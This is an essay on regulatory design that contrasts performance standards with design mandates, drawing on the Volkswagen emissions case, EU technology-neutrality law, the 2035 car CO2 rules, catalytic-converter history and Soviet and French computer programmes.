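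The performance standard also gives firms more reason to look for new methods. A firm that invents a $20 method can use it at once. Under the design mandate, it must first persuade the government to change the rule, so it has little reason to pay for the research. Some design rules contain an equivalency clause, which permits any method that works as well as the required one, but the firm has to prove that its method does and cannot be sure that officials will agree. Neither rule gives a firm a reason to cut more than 50 tonnes, whereas a tax on each tonne would.

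Design mandates usually give firms more certainty, because a firm that installs the required device knows it has complied. A small firm facing a performance standard may have to guess what will pass. Maxwell and Bourreau, in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, describe a compromise in which the rule sets a result and lists some technologies that achieve it, but lets firms use others. Performance standards can also become complicated. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whom Montgomery and colleagues quote, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent decades adding detail to its tests for nitrogen oxides from engines. Manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to understand the tests.

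### Measures, tests and inspectors

According to the economist David Hemenway, a performance standard consists of a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. For a diesel car sold in the United States in the early 2010s, the requirement was clean exhaust. The criterion for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. For the test, a technician ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds.

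A rule that requires a result has to target something close to the harm it is meant to prevent. American federal rules on petrol limited the vapours that help to form ozone, a main ingredient of smog, and let refiners decide how to comply. Maximilian Auffhammer and Ryan Kellogg found in 2011 that these rules did not improve air quality, because refiners removed the compounds that were cheapest to remove, which were not the ones most likely to form ozone. California's less flexible rule required refiners to remove particularly harmful compounds, and air quality there did improve.

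The test also has to represent ordinary use, and an inspector has to be able to run it. American rules for commercial spaceflight require crew members to show they can withstand the stresses of flight well enough to do their jobs safely. Montgomery and colleagues point out that the rule does not specify a test, so an operator cannot tell whether a crew member must succeed nine times out of ten or ninety-nine out of a hundred. Officials could also demand hours of trials from one company and minutes from its competitor.

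### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the American emissions limit in the laboratory but not on the road. Their software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a known speed pattern while nobody turns the wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully when it detected these test conditions and reduced their effect at other times.

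In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit except on a hilly route, so a diesel car could meet the limit on the road. The EPA later said the Volkswagens emitted up to 40 times the limit. In September 2015, after American regulators had threatened not to approve its next year's models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat the tests. It said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

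A simple design mandate would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars had the right equipment. The Jetta contained a trap for nitrogen oxides and the Passat a system that neutralised them with urea, so an inspector with a checklist would have passed both. Inspectors needed a less predictable test. From September 2017 the European Union also required new car models to pass a test on the road, although at first it let them emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in that test.

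A published, repeatable test lets manufacturers know what they have to achieve, but it also lets a dishonest manufacturer write software that recognises the test. Regulators can keep most of that certainty by publishing the limit and the range of conditions in which it applies, then choosing the test route and cars without warning.

### When to specify the design

A performance standard is a poor choice when the result it limits is very rare. Suppose a government allowed no more than one serious accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A country with 50 reactors accumulates only 500 reactor-years in a decade. If its reactors were 20 times as dangerous as the standard permits, it should expect one accident in that time, but the chance of having none would still be e⁻¹, or about 37%. A decade without an accident would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, and an accident would reveal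 the danger too late. Maxwell and Bourreau accept nuclear safety as an exception to their general preference for performance standards, because compliance is hard to verify and the danger is great. With a design standard, a regulator can at least check that a reactor has a containment building and a second source of cooling.

A rule that requires a result is also hard to enforce when the result takes years to appear. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that set out how buildings should perform. Builders adopted new kinds of wall and untreated timber frames, and thousands of houses later leaked and rotted. Inspectors could not tell from a newly finished house whether its frame would be dry ten years later, and builders had already been paid by the time frames rotted. The political scientist Peter May, cited by Montgomery and colleagues, blamed the poor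 results on a lack of accountability.

Some results cannot be measured at all, or only at great expense, and a rule about compatibility has to specify a design anyway.

A design rule for rare or delayed harms works only if somebody already knows which design is safe. That knowledge can come from tests of individual parts, accidents elsewhere or long experience with similar structures. Without any of these, the government is guessing which design is safe, and the rule requires everybody to use it.

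### Technology neutrality in European law

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should not favour one technology over another that does the same job. It became prominent in European telecommunications law. Before 2002, regulators applied separate rules to telephone, cable and mobile networks. As these networks became digital, they could carry the same services, so separate rules made less sense.

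The EU's Framework Directive of 2002 asked national regulators to give the greatest possible weight to making rules neutral, so that they neither imposed a technology nor favoured one. It still allowed proportionate support for particular services, such as digital television. In 2009 the EU made neutrality the default for radio spectrum licences. In principle, an operator with an old GSM licence could now use the spectrum for a fourth-generation network, but it still had to ask the regulator, which checked whether the change would distort competition.

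Maxwell and Bourreau show that people use the same phrase for three different principles:

| Principle | A rule that follows it | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against a harm should set a result | A limit on radio interference | A duty to use a particular transmitter |
| The same principles should apply to every technology | One test of market power for all networks | A separate law for cable |
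| Regulators should not steer the market towards a technology | Licences that let operators choose their system | Licences that required GSM |

The principles can conflict. European regulators made former telephone monopolies give competitors access to the copper lines running to people's homes. When companies began to lay fibre, an official who wanted the same principles for every technology could argue for extending the duty to fibre. The companies said that uncertainty over such duties discouraged them from building, and some people proposed temporarily exempting new networks.

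Kamecke and Körber (2008), in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications*, thought officials had got technological neutrality wrong. They separated the ban on imposing a technology, which leaves its success or failure to the market, from the ban on discrimination, which allows different treatment for a good reason. Neither ban requires identical rules for all competing services, and neutrality cannot itself justify regulating. The European Commission had deleted the word "metallic" from its description of the lines that regulators should examine. Although the change looked neutral, it removed the reference to the inherited copper network, which was the reason for regulating, and left a description that covered far more than the original problem.

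They prefer rules that specify what a connection can do. For example, a regulator could require access at up to 16 megabits per second and let the owner provide it over copper or fibre. But complete neutrality is impossible. Maxwell and Bourreau observe that engineers have particular technologies in mind when they divide spectrum into channels, and that the width of the channels and the gaps between them largely determine which technologies an operator can use.

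### The case against neutrality

A neutral rule can leave an old technology with a large advantage. Suppose a government requires cars to use 30% less fuel. If manufacturers can achieve this most cheaply by improving petrol engines, they will do so, and nobody will have a new reason to work on batteries. Electric cars then don't get the twenty years of research that might have made them both cleaner and cheaper.

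Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous set out the mechanism in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, scientists improve either a clean technology or a dirty one, depending on where an invention would earn more. An improvement to the more advanced technology builds on a better starting point and usually sells in a larger market, but the less advanced technology makes a scarcer product, which sells at a higher price. If customers can easily substitute one product for the other, the price difference is small and scientists work on the more advanced technology.

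Let Ac and Ad be the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, and ε the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily customers switch between the two. If research is equally likely to succeed in both, then approximately

profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where α is the share of machines in production costs. With α = 1/3 and ε = 3, which are among the values the paper uses, the exponent is 4/3. If the clean technology is half as productive, research on it earns only 0.5^(4/3), or about 40%, of what dirty research earns. Every scientist therefore works on the dirty technology, which widens the gap.

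A subsidy can reverse this. Suppose research improves whichever technology receives it by 10% a year while the other stands still.

| | Subsidy starts now | Subsidy starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Clean productivity as a share of dirty | 50% | 19% |
| Factor by which the subsidy must raise the return on clean research at first | 2.5 | 9 |
| Years of clean research needed to catch up | 8 | 18 |

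Once the clean technology has caught up, research on it pays better than research on the dirty one even without a subsidy, so the subsidy can end. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining the subsidy with a carbon tax, because the tax reduces pollution today and the subsidy redirects research. With a tax alone, the government would have to set a higher rate, and consumption would fall more in the early years. Temporary support is enough only if the clean and dirty products are close substitutes. If they are weak substitutes, the government has to keep intervening.

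Aghion, David and Foray (2007), in *Linking Policy Research and Practice in ‘STIG Systems’*, make a less mathematical objection. Many economists like general tax credits for research because officials do not have to choose projects. They justify the credits by saying that markets fail to reward research properly, yet rely on the same markets to determine which research firms do. Government budgets are not neutral either, because a ministry that refuses to favour anything new usually goes on paying for existing programmes, many of which began as deliberate support for a particular technology.

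One objection to targeted support is that it brings back the knowledge problem. The model contains one clean technology and one dirty one, and the government knows which is which, but a transport minister has to consider batteries, hydrogen, synthetic fuels and perhaps something nobody has invented yet. Aghion and colleagues concede much of this, noting that officials often do not know which firms need to coordinate or what each would gain, and that the United States has repeatedly failed with energy technologies after succeeding with computers.

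The objection is stronger against backing one clean design than against backing clean designs in general. Officials can measure whether a car emits carbon dioxide much more easily than they can predict what a battery will cost in fifteen years. A government can therefore fund research on several low-emission designs rather than one. But it still has to define "clean", and firms will fight over the definition.

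### The European rule for cars from 2035

The European Union has been arguing over this choice for cars. In 2023 it agreed that from 2035 new cars must on average emit 100% less carbon dioxide than in 2021. The law sets a result rather than requiring a particular engine, but regulators measure carbon dioxide at the exhaust pipe, and every engine that burns petrol or diesel emits some. Only battery and hydrogen cars can reach zero, and few manufacturers sell hydrogen cars, so in practice the law comes close to requiring battery cars.

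Much of the argument is about what to measure. A synthetic fuel made with carbon dioxide from the air returns that gas to the air when it burns, so it may add little over the whole cycle, but the exhaust test counts all of it. The same test counts an electric car as clean even if a coal power station charges it. Measuring emissions over the whole life of the car and its fuel would come closer to the real harm, but inspectors would have to trace fuel, electricity and materials across many countries.

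By 7 December 2026 the EU was close to loosening the rule, but had not yet done so:

| Text | Cut in emissions of new cars by 2035 | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 100% | None of the new allowances below |
| Commission proposal, December 2025 | 90% | Manufacturers offset the remaining 10% |
| Parliament's environment committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | Credits for low-carbon EU steel; cars that run only on approved fuels count as zero-emission |
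| Irish presidency's compromise, December 2026 | 90% | 4% of vehicles may run only on sustainable fuels; extra credit for European-made electric cars |

The committee adopted its text by 48 votes to 30, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The steel credits could cover up to 7.5% of 2021 emissions, with the aim of reaching 95% in total. Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, wanted their ambassadors to reach an agreement on 9 December, Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice* reports. Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026) reports that manufacturers would no longer have to offset the last 10% under the new plans. Parliament still had to vote in full session and then negotiate with the governments.

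Supporters of the changes often appeal to neutrality. The road transport lobby IRU welcomed "greater technology neutrality for vans" in *Parliament takes decisive step towards pragmatic EU vehicle decarbonisation*. CleanTechnica's *Joint Letter on the Revision of the CO₂ Emission Standards* (2026), a letter from opponents published by the campaign group Transport & Environment, argues that counting combustion cars as clean would make the signal to the market less clear.

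Accepting low-carbon fuels could make the rule more neutral, if the fuels really are low-carbon. The other allowances have little to do with neutrality. Under the committee's text, a small electric car made in the EU counts as 1.4 cars when officials calculate a manufacturer's average. If a company sells 80 such cars and 20 petrol cars that emit 120 grams per kilometre, its true average is 24 grams, but its official average is 2,400/(80 × 1.4 + 20), or about 18. The credit therefore makes the official average a less accurate measure of the harm from emissions. It is also industrial policy inside an emissions standard, because an identical electric car built in China would not earn it.

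The looser targets would probably not turn research back towards petrol engines by themselves. If the remaining combustion cars emitted as much as the average new car of 2021, an 87.5% cut would limit them to one sale in eight, so manufacturers would still need to sell mostly electric cars. The repeated changes to the rules may do more damage, since a company deciding whether to build a battery factory needs to know how many electric cars its competitors will have to sell in 2035. In June, Euronews' *Seven EU countries push Brussels to stick to car emission rules* (2026) reported that seven governments wanted to keep the rules.

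The fuel allowance also creates a new problem for inspectors. Synthetic petrol can be chemically almost identical to ordinary petrol, so no exhaust test can show which one a driver has bought. Regulators would have to track the fuel from the refinery to the tank, or require cars that will not start on the wrong kind. The second option would again let a company cheat with software.

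## Catalytic converters: emission limits that settled the design

Exhaust limits had come close to choosing a technology before the European rule for 2035. American law from 1970 and European law from 1989 limited the grams of pollutant a new car could emit but named no device. By 1993 nearly all new petrol cars in both places had a three-way catalytic converter.

### How a catalyst cleans exhaust

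Regulators wanted to cut three pollutants. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) come from incomplete combustion. Nitrogen oxides form when an engine runs hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine, so making fuel burn more completely often produces more of them.

An oxidation catalyst is a canister in the exhaust system that contains a little platinum and palladium. On the hot metal, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water, but nitrogen oxides pass through unchanged. A three-way catalyst also contains rhodium, which helps remove the oxygen from nitrogen oxides, leaving harmless nitrogen.

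The three-way catalyst works well only if the engine gets almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) gives the ideal as 14.7 kilograms of air per kilogram of petrol. With more air (a lean mixture), carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with the spare oxygen instead of taking it from the nitrogen oxides, so the nitrogen oxides remain. With less air (a rich mixture), there is too little oxygen to clean up the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A computer therefore keeps adjusting the fuel supply, using signals from an oxygen sensor in the exhaust.

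Lead ruins both kinds of catalyst, so a car with either kind needs unleaded petrol. Refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and its residue coats the catalyst's metal and keeps the exhaust from reaching it.

### The American deadline

In the 1950s a Los Angeles County official wanted to require emission controls on cars. The county's lawyers told him he could not until somebody had perfected a device and put it on the market, which left carmakers with little reason to perfect one. A 1963 California law put some pressure on them by requiring controls within about a year of the state certifying that practical devices existed. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a history of the three-way catalyst written for the US Department of Transportation, carmakers told the state in March 1964 that they could not fit controls before the 1967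 models. In June California certified four devices, three of them catalysts from independent suppliers. In August the carmakers found that they could meet the requirement on 1966 models with their own engine adjustments.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 went further by requiring a result that no existing product could yet meet, an approach known as technology-forcing. The Act's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, said that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could stop car production altogether.

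| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for 1970 models | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| 1970 act, for 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1970 act, for 1976 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Actually in force for 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Actually in force for 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The EPA could postpone the limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and failed. It refused in 1972, but a federal court told it to reconsider. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) postponed the limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and the agency postponed the nitrogen oxides limit three months later. Further delays followed in 1974, 1975 and 1977. The hydrocarbon limit finally applied to 1980 models, five years late. Congress also relaxed the final limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

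The EPA meanwhile replaced the old limits with interim ones for 1975, which, according to Dexter, it set to strongly encourage the use of oxidation catalysts. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits instead. General Motors undercut them by testifying that catalysts were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. Engineers had been cutting emissions by tuning engines in ways that wasted fuel. With a catalyst to clean the exhaust, they could tune for efficiency again. General Motors had also spent an estimated $215 million on catalysts and wanted to recover it. The company had become one of the limits' supporters, and it fitted catalysts to all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have passed without them.

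The catalyst also depended on the oil industry. In 1972 the catalyst maker Engelhard ran a converter for 50,000 miles within the original 1975 limits. Ford dismissed the test partly because Engelhard had used lead-free petrol, which Ford said would not be on sale by 1975. No carmaker could solve this problem alone, and petrol stations had little reason to stock a fuel that few cars needed. According to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, in 1974 the EPA began to require unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

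Britain later relied mainly on persuasion to get motorists to use unleaded petrol. In 1988 a minister said that 50 of every 80 motorists could use it but only one did, although it was cheaper.

### Honda's engine and the limit on nitrogen oxides

In December 1972 the EPA certified that Honda's CVCC engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst. A spark lit a small pocket of rich fuel-air mixture, and the flame then spread through a much leaner mixture, which burned more completely. Ford and Chrysler had licences to make the engine. A National Academies committee told Congress that the engine had created a "major quandary", because it also looked likely to meet the 1976 limits while the industry was preparing to rely on catalysts.

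Honda's success shows that the act left the choice of design open. Chrysler used the same freedom to develop a lean-burn engine, which ran on 18 kilograms of air per kilogram of petrol, about 22% more air than the fuel needed to burn. It produced little carbon monoxide and saved fuel. But Dexter reports that neither company's engine could meet the strictest limit on nitrogen oxides without extra devices that might have severely reduced its performance. Chrysler cut its plans for 1976 from 200,000 lean-burn cars to 65,000, and some observers blamed the regulations more than the engineering.

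The three-way catalyst could meet that limit, although in early 1975 a General Motors vice-president called it "a theoretical possibility". Volvo and Saab had more reason to try it, because rising costs were hurting their American sales. They worked with Engelhard and the German parts maker Bosch. In June 1976 California published results for four Volvos, which averaged 0.20 grams per mile of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. These averages were below every limit in the 1970 act, and the cars used less fuel than the Volvos on sale in most other states.

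The results appeared while Congress was considering whether to drop the limit on nitrogen oxides. Ford's head of car engineering called the announcement "half a press release", and critics fairly objected that the system had worked only on a four-cylinder engine and that its sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. But within two years General Motors decided to fit three-way catalysts to all its 1981 cars. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown in time that the system was practical, and Congress might have weakened the limits.

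According to the National Research Council's sales figures, about 17% of new cars had no catalyst in 1975, 8% in 1979 and none in 1980. In 1981, 69% had a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both, and the other 31% still used oxidation catalysts. The American limits had therefore made some kind of catalyst unavoidable by then, but had not yet made the three-way type universal.

### Lean-burn against catalysts in Europe

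Europe made its choice later and with much more evidence. *Liberal Environmentalism* (Ballor, 2023) describes the positions in the mid-1980s. Germany wanted American-style limits and planned to require catalysts. Its public was worried about acid rain, Bosch could supply the parts, and BMW and Daimler-Benz already exported to the United States. Britain and the European subsidiaries of American carmakers preferred lean-burn engines, which British manufacturers had developed. Peugeot had invested in lean-burn too. French and Italian firms sold small, cheap cars, and a catalyst would raise the price of these by a larger percentage.

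A 1985 compromise set American-style limits for large cars only. It gave medium-sized cars more time, which kept lean-burn engines viable. It also put off the final decision on small cars, which made up about half the market. Denmark thought the deal too weak and blocked it until 1987.

The argument then came down to one number, the combined grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides that a small car could emit during a standard driving test. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1988), the official report of the British Parliament, the transport minister Peter Bottomley set out what each proposal would mean:

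| Limit per test | Design needed on most small cars | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 grams | Lean-burn engine, no catalyst | Little extra |
| 8 grams | Simple catalyst, with lean-burn still possible | 4.5% more than under the existing 19-gram limit |
| 5 grams | Three-way catalyst with electronic control | 13 to 15% more than under the existing limit |

Britain wanted a limit of 12 grams but accepted 8 to get an agreement. The European Parliament then threatened to reject the deal. Rejection would have meant that the member states could adopt it only unanimously. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland had already adopted limits like the American ones, and European elections were approaching. The European Commission moved to 5 grams, and Britain accepted this in May 1989. British carmakers were content for the 5-gram limit to apply from 1993, according to Hansard's *Vehicle emissions*. They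 had complained that the unsettled limit forced them to develop engines for several possible outcomes.

The governments approved the stricter limits for small cars that summer. A 1991 directive, known as Euro 1, covered passenger cars generally and took effect in 1992 and 1993. AirClim's *Factsheet emission standards* (2025) states that the directive forced carmakers to fit three-way catalysts to petrol cars. A 1985 directive had already prepared the fuel supply by requiring every member state to make unleaded petrol available by October 1989.

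### What lean-burn might have saved

Carmakers could not simply add a three-way catalyst to a lean-burn engine, because its exhaust contains too much oxygen. Bottomley estimated that a three-way catalyst with its fuel controls would worsen a small car's fuel economy by about 10%. For a car that burns 600 litres of petrol a year, that means about 60 extra litres and 140 extra kilograms of carbon dioxide. The government acknowledged in Hansard (1989) that the new limits would do nothing about carbon dioxide and might in some cases make emissions worse.

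Joan Ruddock, speaking for the Labour opposition, replied that research put the efficiency gain at 20% for lean-burn cars and 18% for cars with catalysts, a difference of only two points. Bottomley objected that she was crediting the catalyst with improvements that came from newer engines. His objection was sound, and a similar problem weakens the better evidence on her side. *Progress Toward a European Market for Exhaust Emissions Catalysts* (Searles, 1987) found only marginal differences in fuel economy between models on sale with and without catalysts, but such models can differ in other ways too. Catalysts probably did reduce fuel economy, but neither side offered a comparison that isolated their effect.

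Lean-burn's critics had a stronger case on nitrogen oxides. The European test imitated slow city driving, and Searles found that nitrogen oxide emissions rose at higher speeds without a catalyst to control them. Van Beckhoven and Rijkeboer (1989), in *Emissions Performance of Abatement Technologies Over the Proposed EEC Extra-Urban Driving Cycle*, compared lean-burn with an oxidation catalyst to the three-way catalyst on a faster cycle. Lean-burn was clearly better on carbon monoxide, and the three-way catalyst was better on nitrogen oxides. The Labour MP Tony Lloyd cited calculations that the earlier compromise would cut nitrogen oxides by 12 to 32% by the end of the century, compared with 60 to 70% with three-way catalysts.

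Van Beckhoven and Rijkeboer speculated that the cleanest petrol engine would eventually combine the two systems, but the new limits left only about four years to develop one. The United States and Japan already had rules that favoured three-way catalysts, so Europe was probably the last large market in which lean-burn could have matured. Boehmer-Christiansen (1990), in *Vehicle Emission Regulation in Europe*, expected that abandoning lean-burn would increase private transport's energy use and the cost of motoring.

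### Results per car and effects on research

A 1990 EPA study estimated that the equipment needed for a 90% cut in emissions cost about $746 per car. Over 50,000 miles, a car that just met the 1981 limits would emit about 185 kilograms less hydrocarbons and 1,530 kilograms less carbon monoxide than one that just met the 1970 limits. It would also emit roughly 150 kilograms less nitrogen oxides than an uncontrolled car. Dividing the whole cost by the combined reduction in hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides gives about $2.20 per kilogram.

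Actual reductions in emissions depended on how well the equipment lasted. Bottomley said he understood that about half of American cars soon failed to meet their limits. For Europe, *Evolution of Emissions Legislation in Europe and Impact on Technology* (1989) estimated that, excluding small cars, the rules agreed by December 1987 would cut carbon monoxide by 90%, hydrocarbons by 86% and nitrogen oxides by 72%.

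The limits also seem to have stimulated research. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) counted 2,098 successful American patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. It used the estimated cost of compliance to measure how strict the rules were. Stricter rules coincided with more patenting by both carmakers and their suppliers in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two toughest laws. Patenting fell from the mid-1970s as Congress and the EPA put off the deadlines. But Lee and colleagues suggest that firms may already have developed the three-way catalyst by then, so the delays may not explain the fall.

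Another reason for caution is that their companion paper (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso 2007, in *Innovation and Technology Policy*) found that patents for car safety equipment rose and fell at much the same times. Regulation may explain both patterns, since safety rules were also tightening in the early 1970s, but so may a general change in how much carmakers patented.

The early history of airbags suggests why the emission deadlines mattered. In 1970 the American road safety agency ordered carmakers to install automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags, from July 1973. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then dropped them, and airbags became common only around 1990. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare this failure with the success of the emission limits. According to Lee and colleagues' summary,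 they argue that carmakers took the EPA's deadlines more seriously because the EPA needed an act of Congress for a long delay, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own rule. Lee and colleagues answer that this argument overlooks the technology itself. Airbags and catalysts posed different engineering problems, and two cases are too few to show how much that difference mattered and how much the agencies' credibility did.

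### Recognising a de facto mandate in advance

Bottomley's comparison of limits of 12, 8 and 5 grams is a good model for checking whether a limit will leave only one design. Officials can list every design that engineers have demonstrated, get test results for each and cross out those that fail. A small car could still meet the 8-gram limit with a lean-burn engine, but only one proven design could meet the 5-gram limit, which Bottomley told Parliament would "effectively mandate" that design.

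The official should apply all the limits together, because a design can meet most of them and still be excluded by one. Honda's engine easily met the limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and only the strictest limit on nitrogen oxides threatened to exclude it. The driving test used to measure emissions matters as much as the limits. In 1988 some governments wanted to add high-speed driving to the European test and set the new limits in advance so that medium-sized cars would need three-way catalysts. The starting date can also determine which design is chosen, if one is already on sale and its rival needs five more years of work.

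Sometimes no design meets the limit, as in 1970. Officials then cannot know which design will succeed, but engineers can already say which ones are incompatible with each other. A limit that requires a three-way catalyst also rules out a lean mixture, so it determines how the engine burns its fuel as well as which device treats the exhaust.

Reliable test results can be hard to get. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a legal settlement had barred American carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969, and that the EPA used public hearings to find out what was possible. Suppliers were useful witnesses because they wanted to sell catalysts, but that could also lead them to exaggerate. They also risked losing business by testifying. Engelhard's officials said at the hearings that Chrysler had dropped Engelhard as a supplier for publicly contradicting the carmaker,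 which Chrysler denied.

If only one design can meet an emission limit, the official should examine that design as carefully as if the rule had named it, including what fuel it needs and who controls its materials. Although the American limit was stated in grams per mile, it made carmakers dependent on platinum and related metals. In the late 1970s the only significant reserves of these metals were in South Africa and the Soviet Union, and Dexter considered neither a secure source.

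## Comparing rival designs: computers, reactors and ciphers

Regulators could compare exhaust systems by driving cars through a standard test. Officials choosing a computer, a reactor or a cipher (a method of scrambling messages so that only someone with the key can read them) had no such test to hand. Somebody had to define a good design, and somebody had to find out which candidates met the definition. These jobs fell to very different people:

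| Choice | Who set the criteria | Who tested the rivals | What happened to the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mainframes, 1967–69 | Ministries and a scientific commission | Nobody tested them side by side | Some lines ended, others continued, partly for the military |
| French computers, 1966 | A government that wanted French ownership | Nobody | The main loser later absorbed the winner |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982 | A ministry and its research advisers | Mainly the project's own researchers | Ordinary processors stayed on sale and overtook it |
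| American power reactors, 1950s | Largely the US Navy, for its ships | The Navy, at sea | Most never reached commercial scale |
| American encryption standard, 1997–2001 | A standards agency, after public comment | Anyone who wished to | Their designs stayed public and usable |

### The Soviet Union copies IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers generally could not run each other's programs. In 1966 the Soviet economic plan called for a similar family, later known as Ryad ("row").

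V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes the domestic candidates in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Boris Rameev's Ural machines came closest to a compatible family, but his institute was too busy building them to take much part. Designers in Minsk wanted to make only small and medium-sized computers. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, which the government had put in charge, doubted that a compatible family was a good idea and did little work on one.

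In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn decided that the new machines should reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that foreign programs would run on them. Levin took over the next month and had six months to produce a plan. He thought the evidence favoured copying, because large companies in the United States, Britain and Germany had all adopted much the same structure and nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write a comparable operating system. Adapting a Soviet machine also posed a technical problem. IBM's computers handled data in groups of eight bits, whereas the BESM-6, the most advanced Soviet computer, used six and the Minsk-32 used seven, according to another article from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum.

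The harder argument was about whose version to copy. Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens offered cheaper licences than IBM, but the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time. It chose IBM's version at the end of 1969, partly because translations of IBM's manuals were already on sale in Soviet bookshops.

Cappiello's thesis on the 1967 decision notes that foreign computers were by then far superior to Soviet ones. But *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) concludes from declassified papers that the authorities ignored alternatives proposed by leading scientists and let departmental interests shape the decision. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* also describes political and bureaucratic intrigue. Levin replies that the quarrel between supporters of IBM and ICL hardly mattered because the two designs were so similar. He was defending his own project, but he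 was probably right that the designs were similar. Even so, a licence might have brought help from the supplier's engineers, which manuals could not replace.

*Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), by the CIA's Office of Economic Research, called copying a sound idea but found the programme at least three years late. Soviet planners had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. Making even 3,000 of a small model a year would have required 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. The Soviet Union made an estimated 30 to 40 million in 1972, enough for 1,500 to 2,400 machines if the armed forces had taken none. Each machine also needed magnetic disc drives, which Soviet factories hardly produced.

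Price was another problem. The ES-1020, a small Ryad model, would cost about 600,000 roubles, while the older Minsk-32 did roughly the same work for 320,000. The Minsk factory therefore planned to triple its output of the obsolete machine. IBM's programs were also harder to adapt than the planners had expected.

The Soviet Union shared the work with its allies. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed reluctantly, since most already had licences to build Western-style machines that were incompatible with Ryad. They formally joined in 1969, according to a separate CIA study. In *Производство вычислительной техники в СССР*, a study of Soviet archives, Bodrova (2026) found that the delays were caused by poor coordination with these countries, sharp budget cuts, planning errors and a shortage of specialists.

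Factories in the Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of the machines. The early failures show that officials had compared designs without checking whether their factories could make them. A native design would not necessarily have done better, because it would have needed the same scarce circuits and disc drives as well as a new operating system. Copying also kept the bloc behind IBM, which had already introduced its next series, the System/370, before the Soviet copies of the previous one reached full production.

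Some native designs survived, though Rameev's Ural line ended. Factories kept making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute developed the Elbrus computers, largely for military use.

### France and Japan back their own designs

The French government also wanted to catch up with IBM, but without depending on Americans. In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Bull, France's leading computer maker. The American government then held up the sale of a large computer that France wanted for its nuclear weapons research. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, which merged two small firms into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

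Officials passed over Bull because its owner was foreign, although Bull had far more customers and experience than CII. They knew how large IBM's lead was but gave more weight to nationality. CII could not develop a full range of computers quickly enough, so its first large machine was an American design built under licence.

*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, finds that the government meant to create a normal commercial industry but instead became the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer, much as a state does when it runs an arsenal. Public offices bought CII's machines, but their orders were little evidence of what customers would have bought if free to choose. In 1975, nearly nine years into the programme, the government approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the French subsidiary of another American company, as *Time* reported.

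France's plan was meant to choose a computer, but its most lasting results came from research. It set up a public institute, now called Inria, where Louis Pouzin's team built the Cyclades network in the 1970s. Cyclades sent each packet of data separately, and the designers of the internet's protocols borrowed from it.

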